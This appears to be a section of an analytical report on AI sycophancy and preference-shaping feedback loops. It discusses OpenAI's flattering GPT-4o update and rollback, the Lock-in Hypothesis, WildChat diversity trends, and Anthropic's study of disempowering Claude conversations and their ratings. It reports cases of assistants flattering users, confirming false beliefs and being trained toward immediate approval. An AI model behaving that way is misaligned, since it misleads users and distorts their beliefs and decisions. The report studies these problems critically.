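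Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it now considers a mistake.

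The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI attributed the problem to its reliance on people's immediate reactions and admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

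This is good evidence that users' approval can favour a version that the developer soon judges to be worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without that signal.

It also doesn't show that users had come to want flattery. Most of them had the new model for only a few days, and the A/B test would have come out the same way if people had always liked agreeable replies, as many participants in the sycophancy experiments did. According to OpenAI, the change was in how people used ChatGPT, with far more of them asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The same flattery could therefore do more harm even if nobody's preferences had changed.

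User feedback also contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model. People may have disliked the flattery more after several days, or the favourable average in a small test may have hidden complaints from a minority. OpenAI published no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which directly addresses the April mistake. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it has the same weakness as final reward, because a user whose preferences the assistant has changed may also be satisfied in the long term.

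### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that a feedback loop that changes what people think will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so such a loop could affect much of the public at once.

In one mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate the same unknown number. The AI bases its estimate on what people believe, and each person combines that estimate with their own noisy measurements. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again when the AI's estimate reflects it.

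Two numbers control the strength of this effect. The AI trusts each person to the extent λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to the extent λ₂, where 0 means ignoring the other's belief and 1 means taking it at face value. With N − 1 people, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of the repeated evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 0.9, each echo carries 10% less weight than the last, and new measurements bring the group to the truth. If it is 1.1, each echo carries 10% more weight, so after 50 trips it has more than 100 times its original weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, which is too slow to outweigh the early ones. The group becomes ever more confident in an estimate that rests mostly on its earliest evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will not settle on the true value.

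With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 once both kinds of trust are above 0.1. With millions of users, much lower trust would be enough, but the researchers note that trust tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI divides one unit of trust equally among its users, the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem does not give the size of the group's error, which could be tiny if the group's early measurements were plentiful and accurate. The model also leaves out people's own attempts to check facts and what an AI learns from sources other than people, both of which Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in.

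The double counting also applies to ratings, although preferences may have no true value to converge on. When the developer in the invented case treats the second round's 75% approval as independent confirmation that people like warm replies, it makes the same mistake as the people in this model.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised their views back to them. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One group's average rose from near the middle to around 0.9. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and nobody received any new evidence. Since one model played every part, its leanings may also have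 contributed to the agreement.

### Diversity in the WildChat records

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They removed almost 98,000 conversations that looked automated. They extracted the concepts people had mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with general categories branching into specific ideas.

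The main measure of diversity runs from 0 (all concepts are identical) to 1 (they are unrelated). In a tree of a million concepts, for example, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing any two concepts that users mentioned held a thousand. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, diversity on this measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also predicted that the trend would turn downwards when the site switched to a version trained on newer human data, and it did at all three switches they could study. Other measures of diversity gave mixed results for one of them.

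This test assumes that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at a switch suggests that the new version caused it. But the mix of users can also change suddenly. If half of a site's users discuss religion and half discuss politics, and a new version elsewhere attracts those who discuss religion, the remaining messages become less varied although nobody's views have changed. One version dates from mid-June 2023, so it may have arrived near the end of the school year, when many students stop asking for help with essays. People may also have moved some kinds of question from one model to the other.

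To reduce this problem, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07). All six measures describe the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate results would be.

Even if the new version caused the fall in diversity, that would not establish the loop. The version might give more uniform answers, which people echo in their next message, or it might be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests for them. Either could happen without the version having learned anything from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why diversity fell, and they call the evidence preliminary. A narrower range of topics also does not by itself show that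 people came to hold false beliefs or that their preferences changed.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Companies can study their own users more directly. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for three ways an assistant could disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, making value judgements for them, and taking over decisions or actions that should express their own values.

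A small model first removed conversations irrelevant to these, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. For instance, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

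The grades mostly measure potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards. The researchers counted harm as having occurred only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude wrote. The rate for severe potential to distort actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

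| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had become distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgements had become distorted | none found |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Willison (2026) quotes another Anthropic study, of people seeking personal guidance, in which a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

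Claude emphatically agreed with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did, and users came back for more of this agreement. Some asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its suggestion word for word and returned for the next one. As with the simulated pharmacist, much of this could happen without people's preferences changing.

About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an assistant learned to target susceptible users when they made up 2% of all users, about six times that proportion. The comparison is only rough, because not all vulnerable people reward harmful encouragement and some people who reward it are not in crisis.

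### How users rated these conversations

The researchers studied ratings in a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

When the harm appeared to have happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. People whose actions or value judgements had become distorted gave ratings well below average, but this was to be expected because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. Training an assistant on these ratings would teach it to avoid mistakes that users notice, but could reinforce mistakes that they miss.

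Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, which weakens the comparison. People who ask for reassurance may rate generously whatever reply they get. The pattern held across subject areas, so harsh ratings for failed code do not fully explain it.

Developers also train on signals other than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then generated 32 replies to each and chose the one that Anthropic's ordinary preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model did not strongly favour them, but it did not correct for them either.

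Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. Using Claude may have led people to trust it with more personal matters. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Better models could raise the share simply by reducing complaints about failed tasks. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 200 of the others disappear because the tasks no longer fail, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.5% with no increase in worrying conversations. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot be the whole explanation, because rates also rose within those subjects, but the researchers could not choose among the other explanations.

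The study examined each conversation separately and did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether talking to Claude changed what people later wanted from Claude.

### Stated policy

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. OpenAI has now organised the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, by which OpenAI means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to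 hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, contains the passage closest to the problem of changing preferences. In it, OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate, but that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise such points, for example before the user sends an angry email. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

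This is a sensible compromise for a single decision. It helps less with Alice, who asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for junk food. Both her earlier request and her later one are real decisions, not predictions. The model could remind her of the first and let her choose, but it would then be serving her current preferences, which its own earlier replies may have shaped. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

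Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI is still exploring training methods to teach the values and has promised to share results later. Models' behaviour can differ greatly from policy. When OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

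Rules for a model's replies also do not determine how a company chooses between versions of the model. If the company takes patterns of use into account, as OpenAI's A/B tests did in 2025, a version that keeps people talking can be chosen even though none of its replies breaks a rule against manipulation. To measure the effect of the new guidance, OpenAI could randomly assign users to models trained with and without it, and ask them weeks later whether they stand by the decisions they made with the model's help.

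### What company logs could show

A company that runs an assistant knows which version each person used, whether versions were assigned at random, and who stopped using it. It can also study the many people who never rate a reply. Outsiders can test a public model's replies, but they can't see any of this data, or which signals went into the model's reward and how they were weighted. OpenAI could retrain its April 2025 model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and measure how much of the flattery disappeared.

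OpenAI's A/B test also made it possible to look for lasting effects on users. Some people had the flattering model before everyone else did. After the rollback, when both test groups were using the same older model, OpenAI could have compared their ratings. Lower ratings for frank replies from the group with earlier access would probably have meant that the extra exposure had changed how they judged an assistant. OpenAI would also have had to question them to learn whether their wants had changed or only their rating standards. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports such a comparison. The extra exposure may have been short, so a company that wanted a stronger test could keep a random group of users on an older version for several months.

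Some outside researchers have begun to get partial access. In a 2026 pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 coding sessions for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The METR sample spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. Anthropic paid for the analyses, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final set-ups.

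Samples of this size are large enough for studying common behaviour but small for studying rare harms. At the rate found in December 2025, 250,000 consumer conversations would include about 190 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If half the sample came from before a release and half from after it, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25 cases, so researchers would struggle to detect a change of less than about 30%. To see whether anyone had changed, they would also need records that link each person's conversations.

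Even companies don't have all the records they would need. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones to study the year's trend. People also use several assistants, and logs seldom record what followed a sent message or a broken friendship. A company could ask a random sample of new users for permission to keep their records longer and to survey them occasionally about what they want from an assistant, though those who agreed might differ from those who refused.
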